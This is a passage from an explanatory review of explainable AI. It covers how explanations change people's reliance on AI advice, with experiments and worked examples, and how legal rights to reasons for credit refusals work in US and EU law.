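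The exact sum also covers only the last step. It can show that a concept labelled "medical advice" raised the logit of a word, but not how the billions of parameters before the last step activated that concept. Steerling-8B is therefore much harder to follow than Rudin's three rules for predicting re-arrest. The label could also be misleading if the concept responds to other kinds of text. A user can test this by suppressing the concept and checking whether only the medical advice changes.

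## Explanations as support for human decisions

A programmer can delete a passage from a prompt and ask for the code again, but a loan officer who receives a recommendation to refuse an applicant, with a list of SHAP values, usually can't run the model. She has to follow the recommendation or overrule it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) describes the hope that explanations help people judge when to trust an AI's suggestion and when to question it.

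Whether explanations support human decisions depends partly on what researchers measure. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) separate several concepts that studies often mix up. *Trust* is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help in an uncertain situation, and researchers usually measure it with questionnaires. *Reliance* is behaviour, such as how often people follow the advice. *Appropriate reliance* means following advice when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance.

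Suppose the officer decides 100 applications with advice that is right in 80 cases and wrong in 20. The following invented figures show how she does with and without explanations:

| | Advice only | Advice with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust, from 1 to 7 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Right advice followed, of 80 | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong advice followed, of 20 | 8 | 18 |
| Advice followed, of 100 | 80 | 94 |
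| Correct decisions, of 100 | 84 | 78 |

Her trust and her reliance both rise, but she makes six more mistakes. If $p$ is the share of advice that is right, $r$ the share of right advice she follows and $w$ the share of wrong advice she follows, then

$$\text{accuracy}=p\,r+(1-p)(1-w)$$

The explanations raise $r$ by 5 percentage points, which adds 4 points to her accuracy, but they also raise $w$ by 50, which subtracts 10. She is now less accurate than the model alone, which is right 80% of the time. She could match it by following every recommendation, but that would be compliance rather than appropriate reliance.

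Questionnaires can't detect this kind of loss. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea and linked perceived explainability to understanding, trust and reliance. Because the data were self-reported, the survey could not show whether users relied on AI in the right cases. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), people who could talk to an assistant about the model's explanations rated those explanations slightly more useful. Across all conditions, the 306 participants were right 64.5% of the time, while the AI was right 70%.

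### What an explanation can add

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, treat an explanation as information and value it by how much it improves a decision. In their medical example, a doctor decides whether to perform a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Skipping the biopsy scores $\epsilon$, a number between 0 and 1. The doctor should therefore perform the biopsy when the probability of disease is greater than $\epsilon$.

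To find out how much a signal could help, Guo and colleagues imagine an ideal reasoner who knows how often each signal goes with each state of the world and always takes the best action. The reasoner's expected score with a signal $V$, and without any signal, is

$$R_V=\mathbb{E}_v\Bigl[\max_a\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[u(a,s)\mid v\bigr]\Bigr],\qquad R_\varnothing=\max_a\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[u(a,s)\bigr]$$

Here $s$ is the true state (disease or no disease), $a$ is the action, $u$ is the score and $v$ is the value the signal takes for this patient. The difference $R_V-R_\varnothing$ is the *value of information*.

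For instance, let $\epsilon=0.5$, and suppose that half of all X-rays show a shadow. Patients with a shadow have the disease with probability 0.7, and the others with probability 0.1. Without the X-ray, the probability is 0.4 for everybody, so the best policy is to do no biopsies, which scores 0.5. With the X-ray, the reasoner does a biopsy only on patients with a shadow and scores $\tfrac12(0.7)+\tfrac12(0.5)=0.6$, so the X-ray is worth 0.1.

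Now add a model's prediction $\hat y$ and an explanation $z$, such as a heatmap. A procedure has computed $z$ from the input $x$ and the prediction, so once the reasoner has both, there is only one value $z$ can take. Seeing it cannot change any belief about the patient:

$$p(s\mid x,\hat y,z)=p(s\mid x,\hat y)$$

With the same beliefs, the reasoner takes the same action and gets the same score. Guo and colleagues prove this with a theorem by David Blackwell on comparing sources of information. By the same argument, the prediction adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has all the model's inputs. LIME's random sampling wouldn't add anything either, since the draws are unrelated to the patient's health.

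Any benefit must therefore come from helping people use information they would otherwise miss. For example, a tired doctor who overlooks half the shadows would score $\tfrac14(0.7)+\tfrac34(0.5)=0.55$. A heatmap that drew her attention to every shadow would raise her score to 0.6, but no higher.

The ideal reasoner knows far more than any doctor, including how the model behaves. If a heatmap shows that the model relies on a hospital's tag, a real doctor learns something important that the ideal reasoner would already have known. The proof also assumes that the decision-maker sees the whole input. An officer who gets only a score and an explanation, without the application, can learn facts about the applicant from the explanation.

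Guo and colleagues estimated these values from two collections of hospital records and chest X-rays, with $\epsilon=0.5$. Using all the information about the patients raised the score by about 0.12, or roughly 25%. This is the most that any explanation could add for someone who previously ignored the patient's data. This maximum depends on the decision and not on the explanation, so it would be the same for a random heatmap.

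They then calculated how much the explanations could contribute on their own. Showing the most similar earlier patient was more informative than LIME or SHAP, but every method fell well short of 0.12, so a doctor would still need to study the X-ray. Guo and colleagues also included doctors' decisions, which they simulated by applying rules to written radiology reports. The patients' data were still worth about 0.12 to a reasoner who already knew those decisions. This implies that the simulated decisions contained almost no useful information, so it is doubtful that they represent real doctors' decisions well. The example shows room for improvement in principle, but no doctors used the explanations.

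### Pooled results

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest summary of actual behaviour. It pools 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Guo and colleagues cite it as an analysis of 370 studies, but many experiments contributed several effect sizes. Each experiment tested people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

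The results are in units of Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a *g* of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points. People with AI did better than people alone, with a *g* of 0.64, but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, with a *g* of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The first comparison matters to a lender that must have a human make the final decision, and the second to a lender that is free to automate.

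Experiments with explanations did not differ significantly from those without them. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may want to pay less attention to explanations and more to the kind of task and how well people and AI perform alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both, with an effect size (*g*) of 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In one experiment, the AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People scored 55% without the AI and 69% with it on the reviews, and 81% without it and 90% with it on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at recognising when the AI is wrong.

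This is weaker evidence about explanations than about AI advice. The experiments being compared also differ in task, participants and type of AI, and their results varied greatly. An average near zero could result from explanations helping in some settings and harming in others.

Two further meta-analyses focused on explanations. Haag (2025), in *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, found that people classified cases better with the help of explainable AI than without it, but that the explanations were not the main reason. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026) likewise found that adding explanations to AI advice improved performance only slightly. In both, the size of the effect depended on a study's risk of bias, and the 2026 analysis found larger gains in studies with a higher risk. The true average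 gain may therefore be smaller. The two analyses probably share many studies, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They re-examined Vaccaro and colleagues' 74 papers and found only ten in which participants were told the right answer after each case. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice or feedback.

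| Explanations and feedback | Effect sizes | *g* against the better of person and AI | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Perhaps people need feedback to learn what an explanation looks like when the AI is wrong. This would fit Baer and colleagues' experiment with curves, in which people who saw correct heatmaps learned from practice. But the interval in the second row includes zero, and none of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly, and warn that delayed or noisy feedback may not help. A loan officer, for example, may wait years to learn whether an applicant repays,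 and never learns whether the applicants she refused would have repaid.

### Advice with and without explanations

In the most direct kind of experiment, everyone gets the same advice but only some get an explanation. Julian Senoner and others published two such experiments with heatmaps in 2024, one with factory workers and one with radiologists. Sarah Jabbour and others tested heatmaps on doctors and other clinicians in 2023. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), Chen, Li and colleagues used short texts and highlighted words to explain judgements about whether a tutor had praised a student effectively.

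| Experiment | Participants and task | Change from adding explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Senoner and others, factory | Workers checked electronic products for defects (9,600 judgements) | +7.7 points |
| Senoner and others, medicine | Radiologists looked for lung lesions on X-rays (5,650 judgements) | +4.7 points |
| Jabbour and others, sound model | 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure | +1.5 points |
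| Jabbour and others, biased model | Same task | +2.3 points, not significant |
| Chen and colleagues | 47 trained tutors and 48 online workers judged praise | +0.4 to +2.6 points, not significant |

The results of Senoner et al. are the best evidence that heatmaps can improve expert decisions. The participants did tasks from their own professions, and both gains were statistically significant.

Jabbour and others' experiment shows the limits of using explanations to protect people from a faulty model. Clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. Advice from a sound model raised this by 2.9 points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them. Advice from a deliberately biased model, such as one that favoured diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 points with them. The heatmaps may have prevented a little of the damage,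 but most of it remained.

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the AI was right 80% of the time. The written reasons made people follow wrong advice more often and reject right advice less often. For the trained tutors, errors on cases with wrong advice rose from 66% to 75%. Wrong advice made up a fifth of the cases, so this cost 1.8 points of accuracy. Their overall accuracy nevertheless rose by 2.3 points, so errors on the other cases must have fallen by about 5 points. In other words, the text mainly made people agree with the AI. With a less accurate AI, the same text could have lowered their accuracy. (The tutors also got 52% of the cases with wrong advice wrong when they saw no advice at all, so many of those cases were simply hard.)

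There is less evidence about patients than about clinicians. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, people without medical training read radiology reports with AI help, and explanations were associated with more accurate answers. An answer counted as right if the majority of readers agreed with the experts, so the result applies to groups of readers rather than to an individual patient.

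Studies with other comparisons have been less favourable. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Giang Nguyen and others tested heatmaps on ordinary photographs and on dog breeds that are hard to tell apart. On the dogs, people with heatmaps did worse than the AI alone. This doesn't isolate the effect of the heatmaps, because adding a person can lower accuracy even without heatmaps. A more telling result is that the usual automatic scores for heatmaps were poor predictors of how well people and AI did together.

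In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) asked 796 online workers to pick the more accurate of two models that predicted the prices of Airbnb listings in New York. One model had learned from New York data and the other from Los Angeles data. Participants saw bar charts of feature importance for both models. They picked correctly in 61.6% of choices when the charts showed SHAP values and in 54.8% when the charts showed random numbers.

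SHAP charts led people to the right choice 3 percentage points more often than random charts on data with 19 numeric features, and 9 points more often on data with eight additional features. On the second dataset, random charts led to the right choice 60% of the time, although they contained no information. Dinu and colleagues suggest that people relied on the prediction errors on the screen, which were smaller for the better model in six of the ten examples. Without the random charts for comparison, a reader might have credited SHAP with all the accuracy above 50%.

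### Explanations with no content or the wrong content

Studies in this area use random charts and heatmaps as placebos. Guo and colleagues re-analysed an experiment on fake hotel reviews and found that LIME heatmaps raised people's accuracy by 10 points, while random heatmaps raised it by 7. The confidence intervals, 7 to 13 and 3 to 10, overlap. Most of the benefit may therefore not have depended on which words LIME highlighted.

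One possible reason is that any explanation makes people follow the AI more. If a person is right 55% of the time and an AI is right 73% of the time, copying the AI on a random 10% of cases raises the person's accuracy by 1.8 points, and copying it on 40% raises it by about 7. Highlights may also make people read more slowly. Either way, an experiment without a placebo explanation can't show that people benefited from an explanation's content.

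Empty explanations can also raise trust. In an experiment by Malin Eiband and others, people read sentences that sounded like reasons but gave no relevant information. Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues report in *Explanations considered harmful* that these sentences led to about as much trust as real explanations did.

Cabitza and colleagues studied what happens when the advice is right and the explanation is wrong. They gave 22 master's students 19 logic puzzles with answers and explanations from a simulated ChatGPT. One puzzle asked for the odd word out. The AI correctly picked "flowers", but explained that the other words were colours, when the actual reason was that they were names of flowers. The answers and explanations were combined as follows:

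| | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 7 puzzles | 6 puzzles |
| Wrong answer | none | 6 puzzles |

When the AI's answer was right, students were significantly less accurate if the explanation was misleading. Misleading explanations harmed weaker students more than stronger ones. The students' confidence did not differ significantly, so they probably didn't realise anything was wrong.

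Cabitza and colleagues call the study exploratory. The two kinds of explanation came with different puzzles, so the puzzles with misleading explanations may just have been harder. In this experiment, answers with correct explanations were always right, while those with misleading explanations were right only half the time. A student who noticed a false explanation therefore had good reason to suspect the answer, but was wrong to reject it without solving the puzzle.

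Other people react differently to a mismatch. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which most participants who saw a right answer with a flawed explanation tried to reconcile the two instead of doubting the answer. *Imperfections of XAI* (2025), a study of 136 people, found that wrong explanations affected how much people relied on the AI and how well they performed with it, and that people's preferred way of processing information made a difference. A faulty explanation can thus lead some people to reject good advice and others to accept it but learn a false reason for it.

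### Whether explanations make advice cheaper to check

In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and others proposed that these mixed results arise because people decide whether checking the AI is worth the effort, and explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking easier. In five studies with 731 participants, people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance in a hard maze, where tracing a highlighted route is much quicker than finding one. In an easy maze, people could check the answer without help. The benefit was smaller when the explanations were harder to understand, and people relied less on wrong advice when they were paid more for right answers.

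The idea can be put as a simple inequality. Let $c$ be the cost of checking, $L$ the loss from following wrong advice and $p$ the probability that the advice is right, as the person sees it. If a check always reveals an error, it is worthwhile when

$$c<(1-p)\,L$$

If following wrong advice would lose someone £200, and they believe the advice is right 90% of the time, a check is worth up to £20 to them. An explanation can lower the cost of checking, which encourages them to check. But a convincing explanation can also increase their confidence in the advice. If they now believe it is right 98% of the time, a check is worth only up to £4. The same explanation can therefore make people more or less careful, depending on which effect is larger.

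A worker can use a heatmap that marks a defect on a circuit board to see where to look, and may need only a glance to check whether the defect is there. But the tutors in Chen and colleagues' experiment took 10.3 seconds per case with written reasons and 5.9 seconds without them. In another experiment that Guo and colleagues re-analysed, people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive. Most people can do this by reading the review, and the explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points.

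Spillner and colleagues' study shows how little effort people may spend on an explanation. Their 283 participants predicted which university students would drop out, gave a first answer, saw the AI's suggestion and then decided. In 44.8% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on this last step. Some explanations contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong option, and 87% of those who saw it failed to follow it. The AI had agreed with their first answer in all of those cases, so they had little reason to read on. In general, people spent about half as long on a suggestion that agreed with their first answer as on one that didn't. Spending less time is sensible when agreement is good evidence that the answer is right, but it means hardly anyone will read the explanation when the person and the AI make the same mistake.

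The account doesn't easily explain the fake hotel reviews, where accuracy rose even though highlighted words don't let anyone verify that a review is fake. Guo and colleagues also reject the more general claim that an explanation has to let people verify the advice. They think information can help by directing people to something they already know. An officer who learns that the model is unreliable for self-employed applicants can't check any single recommendation more easily, but she knows when to trust her own judgement.

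*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) supports this objection with an experiment on confidence scores. Its 110 participants answered questions, saw an AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their own answers. In four groups, the AI was right 66% of the time, but its confidence scores differed in how well they separated right answers from wrong ones. Participants' final accuracy ranged from 67% to 78% and was higher when the scores separated them better. A fifth group also reached 78%, with an AI that was right only 55% of the time. Each group had just over 20 people, and Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall benefit from showing confidence. Still, the result suggests that a single number can help people decide when to overrule the AI, even if it doesn't make any answer easier to verify.

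The effort needed to check advice therefore seems to explain part of the pattern. Outside maze experiments, researchers have mostly judged whether an explanation made advice easier to check after seeing the results, and it is easy to find a reason to say so when the explanation worked. A better test would measure how long people take to detect wrong advice with and without each explanation, then use those times to predict which explanations will help a new group.

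### Thinking before seeing the advice

Another approach is to change when people see the AI's recommendation. Someone who sees it before forming their own answer may look only for reasons to agree with it. In a *two-step* procedure, people commit to their own answer, then see the recommendation and make a final decision.

Spillner and colleagues summarise three experiments on a two-step procedure in which people answer before seeing the AI's advice. In 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen found that the procedure improved the joint performance of people and AI. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and others tested it alongside two other ways of making people think. These methods reduced over-reliance more than simply showing an explanation did, but participants liked them less. Riccardo Fogliato and others found that people who had answered first were less likely to agree with the AI.

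Less agreement with an AI is useful only if the advice people stop following is mostly wrong. In the earlier example, the loan officer with explanations follows 95% of the right advice and 90% of the wrong advice. If answering first lowered these shares to 87.5% and 40%, her accuracy would rise from 78% to 82% with an AI that is right 80% of the time. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, her accuracy would fall from 91% to 86%, because she would reject more good advice than bad. Whether to make people answer first therefore depends on the AI's accuracy, and a lender could require it only for the kinds of application on which the model often fails.

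*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested a different way of encouraging thought. Participants reported illegal online content under the European Union's Digital Services Act. Some received conventional explanations, and others used "evaluative AI", which gives evidence for and against the options instead of defending one recommendation. Errors by the AI lowered accuracy in both groups, but significantly less with evaluative AI. The median decision took 236 seconds with evaluative AI and 204 with conventional explanations. The extra 32 seconds would matter little to someone reporting a single post, but would add almost an hour to a moderator's review of a hundred posts.

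## Explanations given to people affected by a decision

A loan officer who doubts a model's recommendation can overrule it, but a rejected applicant usually learns the outcome from a letter. She may want to know the actual reasons for the refusal, whether she has grounds to challenge it, or what to change before she applies again.

A feature attribution mainly helps people understand the reasons for a decision. In the lender example, the two values of −1/2 correctly identify both failed requirements, but they don't show that the applicant would need to meet both to get the loan. For advice on what to change, she needs a counterfactual explanation, such as "You would have received the loan with a sufficient income and a clean repayment record."

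Counterfactuals are less good at giving reasons. Suppose the lenient lender, which approves anyone who meets either requirement, tells an applicant who meets neither that a higher income would have got her the loan. That is true, but a clean repayment record would also have got her the loan, and she won't learn this from the explanation.

Either kind of explanation can give her grounds for a challenge if it names a wrong entry in her file or a factor that the lender may not use. Discrimination is harder to spot. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). A letter that accurately gives "rental history" as a reason could still show no sign of this, so somebody has to compare the decisions on many applicants to find out.

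The quality of explanations isn't a good substitute for that comparison. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, trained a language model on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, with and without a penalty meant to reduce stereotyping. Over five repetitions, the penalty consistently worsened the sufficiency scores of SHAP explanations but did not reduce the differences between demographic groups. The experiment shows that explanations can change for reasons unrelated to fairness, but because fairness didn't improve, it can't show whether explanations would have reflected a real improvement.

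### Reasons for refusal in American law

American lenders that refuse credit must send the applicant a letter, known as an *adverse action notice*, that gives the principal reasons or tells her that she can ask for them. The requirement comes from the 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The details are in Regulation B, for which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is responsible.

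The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The commentary also states that more than four reasons are unlikely to be helpful. In the lender example, a letter that named income and repayment record, without any numbers, would probably satisfy these rules. It wouldn't have to mention that the applicant needs to correct both.

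Lenders can choose their own method of selecting reasons, and the commentary gives two examples for credit scores. One compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who scored at or just above the pass mark. The other compares them with the average among all applicants. The two can give different answers, as in this invented case:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
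|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 10 | 25 | 28 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 30 | 45 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant falls 15 points short on income and 10 on credit history, so income is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, she falls 18 points short on income and 25 on credit history, so credit history is the main reason. When a score is a plain sum of points, these shortfalls are the SHAP values with the sign reversed, using each group as the reference. The law therefore accepts at least two reference inputs.

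A reason can also name the right factor but misstate the problem with it. ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) describes a bank that refused a mortgage because it couldn't determine whether the applicant's income would continue. His current income was sufficient, so the journal advised against giving "insufficient income" as the reason. An attribution to a column called "income" could not have shown whether the problem was the amount of income or its continuity.

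In a 2022 circular, the CFPB stated that lenders using complex algorithms must give applicants accurate reasons, just as other lenders must. A 2023 circular covered the proper use of sample forms. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The SBA Office of Advocacy notes in *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) that the withdrawals are "not necessarily final". Lenders have lost a clear statement of the regulator's position, but they must still give accurate reasons, because the statute and the commentary still apply and neither makes an exception for models that are hard to explain.

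What applicants can do with those reasons has changed more. In April 2026 the CFPB removed the "effects test" from Regulation B (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). Under that test, a lender could break the law through a practice that unintentionally disadvantaged a protected group. The CFPB now maintains that the Act doesn't recognise such liability. The change took effect on 21 July, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB finalizes major Regulation B overhaul* (2026), and a lawsuit against it was still pending in August, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr's *Mortgage Banking Update* (2026). If the rule survives, an applicant who suspects that "rental history" stands in for race will need evidence that the lender treated her differently because of her race, and an adverse action notice is unlikely to contain any.

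Other regulators have not clearly filled the gap. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has issued AI guidance, but the advocacy group Better Markets says it ignores fair-lending risks when algorithms deny credit without clear reasons (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026).

### The right to an explanation in European law

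The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this was a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the question in case C-203/22 on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

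The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person the extent to which different data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which two Shapley values of −1/2 would not provide.

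If a company objects that the information is a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much she can see.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions based on listed high-risk systems, which include most systems for scoring people's creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that uses the system must give the explanation, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

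It is now less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that came into force in July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so its date has arguably not changed. But Article 86 depends on the Act's classification of high-risk systems, which is in the same chapter as the postponed duties. An applicant refused in December 2026 would be safer relying on the GDPR.

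### When provider and recipient have opposed interests

When people have a legal right to an explanation, it usually comes from the organisation whose decision they may want to challenge. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, contrast this situation with debugging or scientific research, where everyone involved wants the most revealing explanation. A refused applicant may use a bank's explanation against it, so the bank has an incentive to choose one that is hard to contest.

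A bank can pick the explanation that suits it without lying. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model's decision has several defensible summaries rather than a single true reason. Using an ordinary black-box model, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person in the German Credit dataset, which has 20 features. If an applicant would have been approved with a higher income, and also if she had lived elsewhere, the bank can send her only the first explanation. Both may be correct, but the second would be more useful to her if she wanted to complain.

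Counterfactuals also depend on the choice of model. The researchers used a model built from decision trees to generate counterfactuals for a typical person in the same dataset. Fewer than half of them also worked for a logistic regression, although the two models agreed on the original decision. On a breast cancer dataset, linear regression had many counterfactuals that changed a single feature, while a random forest with a similarly low error rate had none of this kind. Even honest advice can fail for this reason, since an applicant may spend a year following it and find that the bank has since replaced its model.

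When the bank uses SHAP, it can choose the reference cases it compares an applicant with. Suppose a model deducts points from women. If the bank compares a refused woman only with other women, her sex gets an attribution of zero, because it is the same for everyone in the comparison. If the bank compares her with all applicants, the deduction appears. Bordt and colleagues show with a simple two-group example that such a choice can move almost the whole attribution from one feature to another. An applicant who sees only the numbers can't tell which comparison the bank made.

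People who deal with each other repeatedly have some protection against false reasons, since someone who gives them may lose the other's trust. But an applicant refused by a bank may never deal with it again, and she has no way to test what it told her.

An outside examiner could test a bank's explanation only if she could run the model on cases of her choice. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner with that access should ignore the bank's explanations and look for discrimination directly. Seeing the source code and training data would let her rule out some kinds of manipulation, but she still couldn't identify the correct explanation, because there isn't one. They conclude that local post-hoc explanations are "either trivial or harmful" when the parties' interests are opposed.

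These experiments show that banks have a lot of freedom to choose which reasons they give, but they don't show how often banks abuse it. A bank's interests also partly overlap with an applicant's, since the bank earns money if she comes back with better finances and repays a loan. American law limits the choice by requiring banks to give the principal reasons for their decision, though how much it does so depends on what makes one reason more important than another.

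### Faithful by which criterion?

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that tests of faithfulness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. They use a model with four features and a score of 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations give the features different attributions, and the two highest count as the features that each explanation selects:

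| Attributions | Features selected | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation is the best by one criterion. *Infidelity* is the average squared difference between the change an attribution predicts and the actual change. The first explanation predicts the effect of all four single removals perfectly, so its infidelity is 0. But its two selected features alone preserve only 1 of the 20 points, which gives it the worst sufficiency.

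Shanklin and colleagues don't think that one of these criteria must be the correct one. A list of numbers can be read as different claims about the model, such as a prediction of what happens when a feature changes or a selection of the features that support the result. The purpose of the explanation has to determine which claim is meant, and the explanation is faithful only if that claim is accurate.

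They apply this idea to a procedure that researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed for adverse action notices, and for which the bank later filed a patent application. The procedure works as follows:

1. It groups related features into factors that a letter can name, such as credit history.
2. It compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and divides the difference in score among the factors by Shapley values.
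3. It reports the factors with the largest contributions.

The score is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of default, so a higher score is worse for the applicant.

The law's purpose gives some guidance on which reference profile to use. Congress wanted notices to discourage discrimination and to help applicants correct errors or improve their applications. Shanklin and colleagues argue that this favours a reference close to the approval line, because an applicant needs to know where she fell short of qualifying, not how she differs from an ideal customer. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but its published example uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every feature.

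Their argument is good, but it doesn't settle what the law requires, because the CFPB's commentary also accepts a comparison with all applicants.

Interactions between factors are harder to explain. In one example, a short credit history and high use of available credit add 4 to the score only when both are present. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever the other factors are.

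| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in the score if the applicant corrects only this |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of available credit | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list missed payments and credit inquiries, but correcting either of the other factors would help more. If her file had the wrong figure for credit use, the notice would not prompt her to check it.

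If factors were instead ranked by the effect of correcting each one alone, neither failure would count as a reason for refusal by the lender with two requirements, because correcting only one wouldn't change the decision. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the legal purpose doesn't provide a general rule for handling interactions between factors, and that a lender using Shapley values needs to justify how it divides joint effects.

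A longer notice would reduce the problem. With four reasons, the commentary's suggested maximum, the example letter would name every factor, and their order would matter much less. This would help less for a model with dozens of factors. The analysis also rests on legal texts and invented cases, so it doesn't show which kind of notice leads applicants to find errors or improve their finances.

### What an imperfect reason is good for

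If a letter lists missed payments as a reason for denying credit, an applicant who has never missed one knows to check her credit report. Credit Plainly's *Adverse Action Notice* (2026), a guide for consumers, explains that she can request a free copy within 60 days if the lender relied on the report, and dispute any errors in it. The letter helps her find the mistake even if the Shapley values behind it exaggerated the effect of missed payments, but not if they kept missed payments off the list of reasons.

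Bordt and colleagues prefer testing the model directly, but that doesn't replace giving applicants reasons. An auditor could establish that a model treats groups fairly on average without discovering that one woman's file contains somebody else's debt. If lenders stopped giving reasons because no reason is uniquely correct, she would have less information than she has now.

However, a letter that gives an applicant a plausible but wrong reason for a decision can harm her, because she may drop a justified complaint or waste money on the wrong improvement. Whether she is better off with the letter depends largely on what she can do after reading it.

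Rules that Colorado adopted in November 2026 let people request the personal data behind an unfavourable automated decision and have errors corrected. People can also ask for a human to review the decision, to the extent commercially reasonable, and a company that declines on that ground must give specific evidence. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, although a federal court has temporarily restricted its enforcement, as National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports.

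An applicant who has access to the data depends less on the lender's choice of reasons, because she can look for errors in factors that the letter doesn't mention. The stated reasons still help her decide where to look first when the file has hundreds of entries.

### Interpretable models, auditors and disclosed settings

A lender could avoid post-hoc explanations by using an interpretable model. If it publishes the rule "approve applicants with a sufficient income and a clean repayment record", a refused applicant can work out that she needs to correct both, and check whether the lender applied the rule properly. But the lender still chooses the rule, and a rule that anyone can read may use a proxy such as postcode. With a scorecard of 40 factors, the lender would still need a way to select the principal reasons. Bordt and colleagues expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate,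 but they knew of no research that had tested this where the parties' interests are opposed.

Auditors with access to the model can find problems that no individual applicant could see. They can change only the postcode in a thousand applications and count how many decisions change, or compare error rates between groups using data that the lender did not select. These tests also work on complex models. Bordt and colleagues caution that nobody yet knows which legally relevant properties an auditor can assess by querying a model. Even a successful audit may come too late to help people who have already been refused a loan.

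Mandatory disclosure of settings would do little for most applicants by itself, but it would let an auditor who can run the model check whether the lender used the same settings for everybody. Suppose the lender switched to a more convenient reference in 5% of cases. If each switch changed the stated reasons, a random sample of 100 letters would include at least one such case with probability

$$1-0.95^{100}\approx 0.994$$

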